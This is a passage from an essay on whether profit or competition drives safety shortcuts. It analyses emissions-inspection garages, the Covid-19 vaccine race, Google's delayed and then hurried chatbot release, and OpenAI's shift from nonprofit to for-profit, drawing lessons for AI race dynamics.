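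Shleifer's argument also explains how misconduct spreads better than it explains how misconduct starts. In the example, the first factory to employ children did so before its competitors forced it to. Its owner may have been greedy, or the factory may have been close to bankruptcy, like some of New York's new garages. Competition then pushed all the other owners to do the same.

### The inspectors wanted money too

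The most obvious objection is that garages compete for customers because customers bring money. Every open station in the New York study had this motive, so Bennett and colleagues could show that rivalry affects how much profit-seeking stations cheat, but not that stations would still cheat without the profit motive. This shared motive cannot explain why one station was more lenient than another, but it may still be necessary for any of them to be lenient.

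Testing this would require stations that compete for drivers but gain nothing by attracting them. A station with a fixed budget and salaried staff would probably have little reason to help a driver cheat, even with many other stations nearby. Habte and Holm cite a Californian study in which state officials failed more cars than private firms did. This fits the objection, but the officials had neither profits to earn nor customers to lose, so the comparison changes both factors at once. The most likely explanation for the extra leniency in New York is that the two factors interact, because the garage owner wants the driver's money and the driver can go to a rival.

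Organisations without shareholders can also have reasons to seek money. Shleifer's universities have no owners, but they compete for professors and students, and commercial income helps them attract both. Bennett and colleagues mention an earlier study of nonprofit liver-transplant centres by one of them, Jason Snyder. Centres admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to make them look sicker and move them up the waiting list, and they did this more where there was more competition. More transplants probably meant more revenue for a centre, as Habte and Holm point out, and they also helped its own patients. A law against distributing profits would not have removed either reason for exaggerating.

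### Customers who want the shortcut

The two American cases also differ in who bears the harm from a shortcut, so they don't show that profit is harmless and rivalry is dangerous. A reactor owner who neglects maintenance may lose a million dollars a day, but a garage that passes a polluting car gains a grateful customer while other people suffer the pollution. If reactor owners could have cut costs by quietly releasing something harmful without causing a shutdown, the profit motive might have looked much worse. Competition might have made garages stricter if drivers had wanted a more accurate test and been sure of getting one from a better garage.

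Neither market is winner-take-all or a race to be first. The garages compete for the same drivers year after year, so one that loses a customer can try to win her back at the next test. Even a very lenient garage cannot take over the state, because most people will not cross the state for an inspection. In Polborn's terms, the contest is not very decisive. The New York study varies the number of rivals but not the value of a small lead, so its small effect does not show how much pressure AI companies would feel if a few months' advantage decided who got most of the market.

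AI companies' customers also differ from New York's drivers. These customers may welcome a model that arrives sooner or refuses fewer requests, but they do not want one that deletes their files. Competition for customers could therefore improve the kinds of safety they notice while weakening precautions that mainly protect other people.

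## Covid-19 vaccines: a race with both profit and national prestige at stake

The reactor owners and the garages wanted money but were not racing anyone. In 2020 the developers of Covid-19 vaccines were racing each other, and several governments badly wanted the credit for a vaccine. Russia approved a vaccine that its developers had tested on 76 people, while nine drug companies elsewhere promised to wait for the results of much larger trials. The Russian developers and the nine companies all had rivals and hoped for large sales, so something else must explain the difference.

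### Approval after 76 people

Developers normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. They use the first two, which are small, to look for an immune response and common side effects. In phase 3, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group fall ill. Only this comparison shows whether the vaccine prevents the disease, and the large numbers help reveal rarer harms. If a vaccine seriously injures one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one such injury is about 7% among 76 people and 95% among 3,000.

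On 11 August 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had become the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V. The Gamaleya Institute, a state laboratory in Moscow, had developed it, and its phase 3 trial was due to start the next day. The approval was narrower than the announcement suggested. According to Science's *Russia's Approval of a COVID-19 Vaccine Is Less Than Meets the Press Release* (2020), the certificate covered only "a small number of citizens from vulnerable groups", such as medical staff and the elderly, and did not allow wide use until January 2021.

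A pandemic gives people reasons to hurry even without rivals, because people die while a trial runs. But Russian officials often talked about being first. Putin had ordered them to shorten clinical trials, and MPR News' *Russia clears virus vaccine despite scientific skepticism* (2020) describes winning as a matter of national prestige for the Kremlin. Kirill Dmitriev, who ran the state investment fund behind the vaccine, compared it to the satellite that beat the Americans into space in 1957. Denis Logunov, who led the laboratory work, gave a different motive in remarks published by BNN Bloomberg (2020): "My goal wasn't to be first in the world". He said he wanted to protect his loved ones.

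There was also money to be made. *Russia in the global 'vaccine race'* (2020), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that Dmitriev's fund estimated initial demand at 3 to 5 billion doses, worth about $75 billion. OSW considered these profits more important than prestige. Carnegie Endowment (2021) thought Dmitriev was motivated as much by his wish for standing in the Kremlin as by the financial benefits.

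Russia's state laboratories also raced each other, so public ownership did not remove the rivalry even within one country. The Vector laboratory in Novosibirsk had its own vaccine and backers in the government, and OSW describes the two institutes blocking each other's access to information about patients. The government registered Vector's vaccine in October, also before phase 3.

Svetlana Zavidova, who headed an association of organisations that run clinical trials in Russia, had asked the health ministry to postpone the registration of Sputnik V. Registering it early would not make Russia a leader, she wrote, and would expose Russians to "unnecessary danger". Danny Altmann, an immunologist at Imperial College London, worried that the vaccine might make the disease worse in some people. Researchers could detect this only by comparing thousands of people, he explained in Scientific American's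 *Russia’s Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety*. In an August poll of Russian doctors cited by OSW, 24% were willing to take the vaccine and 52% were apprehensive about it.

### What the trial found

The first efficacy figure for Sputnik V came out on 11 November 2020, two days after Pfizer and BioNTech announced theirs, according to *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19*. The medical journal *The Lancet* published fuller interim results in February 2021. *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports that 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people caught Covid-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 who received a placebo. The published efficacy was 91.6%, meaning that vaccination prevented about eleven in every twelve cases.

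Other scientists doubted the data. Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021), in *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V*, complained that the investigators would not let outsiders check it. The investigators had also changed the trial's main outcome in September 2020, so that it counted cases after the second dose instead of the first, and had not published a reason. Some participant numbers did not add up. Efficacy was also oddly uniform, between 90.0% and 92.7% in every age group, when chance alone should have produced more variation with so few cases in each group.

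Kyle Sheldrick, an Australian researcher, and his colleagues later simulated the trial 50,000 times, assuming that the vaccine worked equally well at every age. According to Chemistry World, the efficacy results for the different age groups were as close together as the published ones in only 0.026% of the simulations. The equivalent figures for four Western vaccines were between 24% and 51%.

*Sputnik Vaccine Efficacy Data Published in Lancet Are 'Statistically Impossible'* (Hoffman, 2022) reports that the Gamaleya Institute replied that a simulation can't be used to check a clinical trial, and pointed to more than 50 other studies of the vaccine. It also reports that the Russian health ministry refused to publish the final results on the grounds that they were a trade secret. Yet both Bucci and Sheldrick believed that the vaccine worked, partly because it resembles other vaccines that do.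 If they are right, the gamble of approving it early succeeded, though nobody could have known in August 2020 that it would.

Sheldrick guessed that the scientists had been under pressure to produce results before other vaccine developers did. He added that a poor result in one age group would have looked especially bad because the public was already receiving the vaccine. Nobody has proved that the data were false. But his second point applies to any product that people start using before its main test, because the testers then have a strong reason to find that it works.

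### Nine competitors promise to wait

On 8 September 2020 the heads of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a joint pledge. They promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after showing that a vaccine was safe and effective in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of expert regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The pledge, which Pfizer published, also commits the companies to high standards in trials and manufacturing and to working towards a sufficient supply, but it includes no penalty for breaking the promise.

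The United States was eight weeks from a presidential election. In August President Trump had accused the FDA of delaying vaccines to hurt him politically. About a week later the agency's head, Stephen Hahn, said that he might authorise a vaccine before the end of phase 3, although he denied acting under pressure from Trump. Medical Xpress' *US floats idea of early approval for eventual vaccine* (2020) reports that the developer would have to request early authorisation, so the companies could prevent it by not applying.

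The FDA, meanwhile, wanted phase 3 data that followed at least half of the participants for at least two months after their final dose. According to KUNC (2020), this was meant to catch bad reactions that take weeks to appear. Pharmaceutical Executive reports that the agency also asked for safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people.

A later staff report by the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the White House had blocked this guidance for several weeks because of its effect on the timetable. Two officials told reporters at the time that it was only under review. On 6 October the FDA quietly published the guidance among other documents, and Trump called it "just another political hit job" (AP, 2022). The guidance made authorisation before the election very unlikely. The FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11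 December.

The companies were still racing. OSW reports that vaccine developers had squeezed the first two trial phases into about six months instead of the usual two to four years. The pledge did not oblige them to finish phase 3, because the FDA was willing to consider interim results, as two of its scientists explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020). The companies saved time wherever they could without weakening the evidence they would need to sell the vaccine.

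### Why a shortcut would not have paid

A vaccine maker's reward depended on safety. The FDA might reject a vaccine without phase 3 results, and the public might refuse to take one that the FDA had approved too easily. Some of the money also depended directly on the evidence. According to OSW, the American government had agreed to buy about 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine if it proved effective.

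A model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) helps show how this changes a race. It has the same trade-off as the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which unsafe development was faster but risked the winner losing everything. With the same 50% speed advantage and a final prize far larger than any earnings along the way, developers who copy whatever succeeds end up taking shortcuts if the chance of a setback is below about 78%. But above 33%, they would all do better if everyone were careful.

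For a company that cuts corners, rejection by a regulator is a setback of this kind. If rejection is nearly certain, the risk passes 78% and careful companies do better, even with the same prize and equally close rivals. Companies seeking profit then have a reason to be careful, as reactor owners did because they lost money in every shutdown. But if the FDA had become willing to accept weak evidence before the election, the chance of rejection would have fallen and cutting corners might have become profitable.

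Russia's leaders also wanted their country to be the first to register a vaccine. This prize did not depend on safety in the same way, because their own health ministry issued the certificate. Selling the vaccine, Sputnik V, abroad was harder. By June 2021 the European Union's regulator had received incomplete clinical data and hardly any manufacturing data, according to The Business Standard's *European efforts to assess Russia’s Sputnik V vaccine stymied by data gaps*. The World Health Organization suspended its own review after inspectors found manufacturing faults at a Russian plant, as The Moscow Times (2021) reported. Neither body had authorised Sputnik V by July 2022, and neither had the FDA.

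Being first to register did not bring Russia the richest markets, but Dmitriev's fund counted 71 countries that had approved the vaccine. Hungary's government approved it even though some specialists at its regulator had concerns about the paperwork. People who had dealt with the Gamaleya Institute also blamed the missing data on inexperience with foreign regulators, so haste may not have been the main problem.

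Russia and the nine companies differed in many other ways, and saying that a state rushed while companies waited oversimplifies the case. Vasily Vlassov, a Russian advocate of evidence-based medicine, argued at an event recorded in CSIS's *The Scramble for a Vaccine* that both Russians and Americans were cutting corners so that they could call themselves number one. He had a point about the politicians. The White House also wanted speed, but it needed a company to apply for authorization and the FDA to grant it.

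### Other explanations for the pledge

The companies were probably protecting their sales. Citeline's *Pharma Stands Up To Trump Pressure With COVID-19 Vaccines Science Pledge* set the announcement of their pledge beside a new poll showing public distrust, and the pledge mentions public confidence as an aim. Caution is profitable when the reward depends on safety, so we don't have to assume that drug companies are unusually conscientious to explain the pledge.

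The pledge may have especially suited the slower companies. They had no phase 3 results to submit, so they gave up nothing by signing and helped to hold back the leaders. The leaders also signed, and they had their own reason to want everyone to wait, because one bad vaccine could have frightened people away from all of them. A summary of an October meeting of FDA advisers (FDA, 2020) records the concern that problems with Covid-19 vaccines could damage confidence in vaccines generally.

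Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation, at least in the United States. The government had already used a 2005 law, the PREP Act, to protect the makers of Covid-19 vaccines from almost all injury claims. Like DuPont's protection at Hanford, this should have reduced the financial risk of taking shortcuts. The companies could still have feared that a scandal would hurt sales of their other products.

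A harder objection to dismiss is that the companies gave up nothing by making the pledge, because the rules already required phase 3 evidence. The companies said they were following existing standards. However, the FDA's October guidance was nonbinding, as Roll Call pointed out, and American law allowed emergency authorisation before a trial was complete. Hahn had just said he would consider it. The companies therefore gave up a real option, but they may never have wanted to use it. So the pledge is poor evidence that competitors will sacrifice much for safety, and better evidence that they will wait when hurrying would not help them win.

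### Whether AI companies have to wait

Han and his co-authors contrast vaccine development with AI. Vaccine developers can profit only if they show that the vaccine is safe and that they followed the procedures, whereas the winners of an AI race can, in most cases, "simply deploy the technologies". They wrote this in 2021, before the main laws on general-purpose AI existed.

Those laws have changed less than one might expect. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before release, though it can restrict or withdraw a model later. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on the risks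 of new models, but they do not have to wait for a licence. China's rules are closer to the vaccine system. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register, although much of what the authorities check is political content.

The remark by Han and colleagues therefore still holds for most frontier models in Europe and the United States. Fines and angry customers can make a careless release expensive, but they come after the release, when the developer may already have won the market. The decision to test for another two months is usually left to the company, and its rivals are free to release their models in the meantime.

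## Google and the release of ChatGPT: the same profit motive before and after a rival

Google did not need a regulator's approval to release a chatbot, so it could choose its own date. It had a working chatbot by 2020 and kept it from the general public for about three years. It then released one less than four months after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned most of its money from search advertising throughout this period. Like the ferry company that had the route to itself until a second boat appeared, Google had the same profit motive before and after it faced a rival.

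### The chatbot that Google kept back

Google engineer Daniel De Freitas began a chatbot as a side project, and the company described it in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. His team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, says Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness (*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Fox Business, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal).

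De Freitas and a colleague, Noam Shazeer, developed Meena into a larger model called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). In its May 2021 announcement, *LaMDA*, Google warned that such models could spread bias and misinformation, and called minimising these risks "our highest priority".

LaMDA did have serious faults. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, asked people to check the model's responses against outside sources, which supported only 73.2% of the responses that made claims about the world. The model was still far behind human performance on this measure and on safety. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) called its method of measuring safety "very early work".

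De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to build it into the company's voice assistant and to offer a public demonstration. They left in late 2021 to start their own company. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

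In early November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that letting people mass-produce AI content without controls would not be responsible, "not at this stage". ChatGPT came out four weeks later (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*), so he was not making excuses for Google having been beaten.

### Why caution paid

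Google's search business brought in $149 billion a year, and the company had at least 90% of the search market. A chatbot could damage this business by giving wrong answers under Google's name. It could also replace the page of links where Google sold advertisements, a danger that Android Authority describes as cannibalising the company's own business model. Current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal that executives worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising.

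At an all-hands meeting in early December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, answered that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to move more conservatively, according to a CNBC story copied by Newsio (2022). He also said the technology was not ready for a broad release.

Companies with less to lose had less reason to wait, as in Gan's model. Shazeer said he and De Freitas had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Microsoft's search engine, Bing, trailed far behind Google's, and Microsoft could use chatbots to improve the workplace software it sold.

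The US Justice Department offered a less flattering explanation during its antitrust case against Google, arguing that the company had held the technology back for fear of losing its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that releasing the technology had been "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about accuracy and toxic language. Each side had a reason to prefer its own account, since Google was defending itself and the government could strengthen its case by showing that the monopoly had delayed a useful product. Safety and profit both favoured waiting, so we cannot tell from the delay alone which mattered more to Google's executives.

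### Code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within days. In December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had largely stepped away from its daily operations in 2019, returned for meetings about its AI strategy.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It ran on LaMDA, and Pichai called it "experimental" (Fortune, 2023). The next day, Microsoft introduced a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

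In Google's first advertisement for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion on 8 February as news of the error spread, although investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's launch. Microsoft's preview also contained factual errors, and the company limited the length of chats after users reported disturbing conversations.

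Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March.

### What happened to the safety reviews

The strongest evidence that Google changed its standards is one of its own slide presentations, which The New York Times reviewed and described in an article reprinted by Khaleej Times. The slides set out a fast-track "Green Lane" for reviewing whether AI products were fair and ethical, and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

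Google relaxed its standards more for some products than for others. The slides listed accuracy, safety and removing misinformation as priorities for its demonstration of a search engine with a chatbot. For some other products, Google would only try to curb toxic or dangerous content, not prevent it. One would expect this from a company protecting its search business, although accuracy also matters more in a search engine than in a tool for making phone wallpaper.

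Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, another reprint from The New York Times, describes a recording that supports the slides. In the recording, Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, tells her staff about a meeting at which Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, spoke to the executives who reviewed advanced technology. By her account, Walker told them that releasing AI was "the company priority" and that they should "get in line". Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

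Gennai also told her group in December that products might not need to meet every standard in full. They still had to score 100% on child safety, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. These remarks appear in Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Bloomberg also saw screenshots of comments by employees who had tested Bard. One employee called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed a February message asking Google not to launch Bard.

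The most serious allegation comes from two anonymous people familiar with the process, who told The New York Times that two of Gennai's reviewers had recommended blocking Bard's release in March, and that she had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied publicly that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, added further risks, and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited release with guardrails and disclaimers. She also said that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She disputes the account of how she handled their evaluation, but her reply gives no reason to doubt that they objected.

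Unnamed workers also told Bloomberg that managers had instructed ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI products. Members of the Bard team told The Information that legal reviews could now take just a day. These faster reviews were not necessarily careless, and some Google employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

The company also became more secretive. According to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a copy of a Washington Post article, Dean announced restrictions on publishing research, and researchers working on language models found it harder to get papers approved after the code red. Structural biologists had similarly reacted to competition by hiding their projects.

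### How a rival can reverse what profit recommends

The same desire for profit can explain why Google waited before it had a rival and hurried afterward. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a chatbot would earn Google $200 million a year but cost it $1 billion in damaged trust and lost advertising. Without a rival, Google would lose nothing by waiting and $800 million by releasing the chatbot, so it would wait if it cared only about profit.

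Now suppose a rival appears. If Google waits, it has a 10% chance of losing a tenth of its $149 billion search business, and a prompt release would prevent this. Waiting now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.1 × $149 billion, or $1.49 billion, while releasing the chatbot still costs $800 million. The same company should now release the chatbot, even though it is no safer. If the chance of losing that business were 5%, waiting would cost $745 million and would still be slightly better than releasing.

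A bigger search business would strengthen both recommendations. If the business and the possible damage to it both doubled, releasing the chatbot without a rival would lose $1.8 billion instead of $800 million. With a rival, the advantage of releasing it would grow from $690 million to $1.18 billion. Having more to lose therefore makes Google more cautious when it is alone and more hurried when it has a serious competitor. In the race models, rivalry makes a given prize more dangerous, and here it also determines whether a larger prize leads to caution or haste.

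The distinction Beath et al. draw between the "profit incentive" and the "competitive threat" fits this example well. Google had little to gain by changing a profitable business, but much to lose if a rival changed it first.

Lemoine predicted much the same thing before Google acted. While ChatGPT was still only a limited threat, he told TheWrap that Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if ChatGPT or another product became a real threat (*Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*). His prediction makes the explanation harder to dismiss as hindsight, although he was a former employee in a dispute with the company.

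### What else changed

Hausman could compare the reactors that utilities sold with the ones they kept, but there is no version of Google that never faced ChatGPT. Other changes in 2022 and 2023 might therefore explain some of Google's hurry.

Better technology is a poor explanation for Google's sudden decision to release a chatbot. Dean said in early December 2022 that the technology was not ready for a broad release, and Google announced Bard about two months later. In April, after the launch, Pichai said in an interview quoted by Murray (2023) that "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem", meaning the tendency of these models to make things up. Google did say it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and it had been demonstrating AI search products internally since early 2022, so it might have released something in 2023 anyway. These improvements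 may also have made an early release less risky than it would have been in 2020.

Public demand is harder to separate from rivalry. Google learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. It would have learned the same thing if ChatGPT had been a university's free experiment that closed after a month. Google might then have released Bard because the risk to its reputation looked smaller, not because it feared a competitor. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public would forgive faults in products labelled "experiments", which suggests that the leaders had noticed this tolerance. But public demand would not explain why they moved so fast, since a company that had only discovered a new market could have spent another few months on Bard's faults.

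Google was also having a bad year. Its search revenue had grown by only 4%, and in January 2023 Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts. The responsible AI team lost at least three members, including its head of governance. Such cost-cutting can weaken safety work even without a race, and slow growth may have made executives more eager for new products. But neither explains why the code red came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

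Microsoft's behaviour shows that the timing of a rival's arrival does not explain everything. Nadella had decided in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that the technology was ready, and had pushed every product team to adopt AI. As the challenger in search, Microsoft had a lot to gain and little to protect. In March 2023, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, and that the difference was sometimes "measured in weeks". Someone who believes the contest is that decisive will see even a short delay as a serious loss.

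### A threat to profit

The strongest objection to blaming the rival is that Google feared ChatGPT because it threatened Google's income. Losing search users to OpenAI would have endangered a $149 billion business. Google already wanted profit before December 2022, so rivalry explains why it changed course then. But the profit at stake probably explains why a popular chatbot from a small company caused an emergency.

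People at Google had reasons besides profit to release a chatbot. De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted to release one for years because they thought it would change how people used computers. After ChatGPT's release, one employee complained that OpenAI was "beating us at our own game", which sounds more like wounded pride than concern for shareholders. Yet executives had resisted the researchers' enthusiasm while Google's search business was not under threat. Google had no serious rival before ChatGPT, so we can observe how it acted without one, but not how it would have acted with a rival and no profits to lose. The case therefore supports the view that profit and rivalry worked together, and gives only weak evidence about what effect pride alone would have had.

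The danger to search may also have been smaller than Google feared. Morgan Stanley analysts remained confident in the company in December 2022, and another analyst said in February 2023 that ChatGPT was too inaccurate and expensive to seriously threaten Google's search business. By late 2023 Nadella was describing his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Google's executives had to act on what they believed about their rival, as the Americans did when they hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany.

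In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own because of competition from Google's Gemini models. Goldman (2025) reports that Altman promised in a memo to release a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. Unlike Google, OpenAI had no search monopoly to protect, and it had begun as a nonprofit.

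## OpenAI: a race that began in a nonprofit

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they were afraid of what Google might build, so it had a rival more than three years before it took on investors. Google, by contrast, was making large profits long before it had a serious rival in AI.

### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

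Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He saw the prize as control over how people would use advanced AI. His fear of a DeepMind victory is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, the loss a team feels when another team succeeds.

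These emails should be read with some caution. Altman was asking Musk for help in 2015 and may have mentioned the rival he thought would worry Musk most. Musk also thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. No such system had appeared by 2019, so OpenAI's founders, like the Americans who feared a German bomb, were probably racing a rival that was further from the goal than they thought.

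Competition with DeepMind cost OpenAI money from the first day. On 11 December 2015, hours before announcing OpenAI, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired. He asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI, which had no shareholders and nothing to sell, raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

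We can't tell from these years whether a nonprofit would drop precautions to win, because OpenAI had not yet built anything very dangerous. The closest test was a decision about how openly to share research. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research freely might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to share less as the technology came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Competition for researchers was already influencing a decision relevant to safety, although Sutskever thought the danger was still far off.

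### How the race came to need investors

In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computing cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later, he estimated that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). The total is less than 2% of $10 billion.

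OpenAI (2024), a selection of emails the company published to defend itself against Musk, dates the agreement on a for-profit company to that summer. When Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Greg Brockman, another founder, replied with a plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018, and later become a government project, at a date he marked with question marks. He seems to have thought that OpenAI should change its ownership whenever the race required it.

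The last stage of Brockman's plan matters because governments can pay for computers without wanting a return, as the American government did when it paid for the reactors at Hanford. Rivalry therefore explains why OpenAI needed capital, but it doesn't fully explain why OpenAI needed profit, which also depended on who was offering the capital. Brockman reported in January 2018 that the people he had approached had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

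Talks with Musk had broken down by then. According to OpenAI, he had demanded a majority of the shares, control of the company and the post of chief executive. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman objected that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and worried that Musk might too.

In the same email, the two founders admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions". OpenAI had no investors yet, but the prospect of shares had already distracted them from the question of control, which the organisation was supposed to answer. They had little to gain by admitting this, and it is the best early evidence that money could change OpenAI's aims.

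In January 2018, Brockman still hoped OpenAI could remain a nonprofit, and he told Musk that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk thought OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". He left in February, and in December he warned, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, between Musk's departure and the arrival of investors. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race with no time for safety. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

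In Armstrong's model, a team that kept such a promise would have zero enmity towards one kind of rival, and so no reason to cut safety to beat it. But OpenAI would decide for itself which projects deserved the help, and its founders had started it because they distrusted the leading project at the time. Two laboratories could both make this promise and still race each other if neither considered the other safe. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology turns out, which gave it a reason to stay near the front of the race until the promise took effect.

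### What the cap limited

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit. It said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal form would let it raise the money while putting the mission first. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The cap resembled the windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. But it had no effect unless the company succeeded on a huge scale. If early investors had put in $1 billion, they would have kept the first $100 billion of returns. Anything above that would have gone to OpenAI's own parent. The cap limited what investors could gain by winning, but took little from founders who wanted a say in how people would use AGI.

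Rivalry had been a reason for OpenAI to allow profit in 2019, and it later became a reason to remove the profit cap. OpenAI said in December 2024 that investors needed ordinary shares before they would provide capital on the scale its competitors were spending. In a public letter in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

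| Period | Legal form | Who could receive profits | Who had control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2015 to March 2019** | Nonprofit | Nobody | The nonprofit's board |
| **March 2019 to October 2025** | Capped-profit company inside the nonprofit | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board |
| **Since October 2025** | Public benefit corporation | All shareholders, including a foundation with about 26% at the outset | The foundation, which appoints the directors |

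Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general, who had to review the change, obtained a stricter rule for OpenAI. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission.

The nonprofit's formal control had already failed once. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. Many of the employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put at risk. They may also have been loyal to him, or afraid that OpenAI would collapse and leave the field to its rivals. The board could not use its legal power to overrule the people who wanted the company to carry on as before.

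### Safety before and after the money

In February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI described a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions while it watched for misuse, and it published the full model in November.

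OpenAI gave up little by being this cautious, because no customers were waiting and nobody else was about to sell a similar product. The caution continued after OpenAI admitted investors, and most of the delay came then. OpenAI also spent months testing GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. If the new legal form alone had made OpenAI careless, we would expect signs of it sooner.

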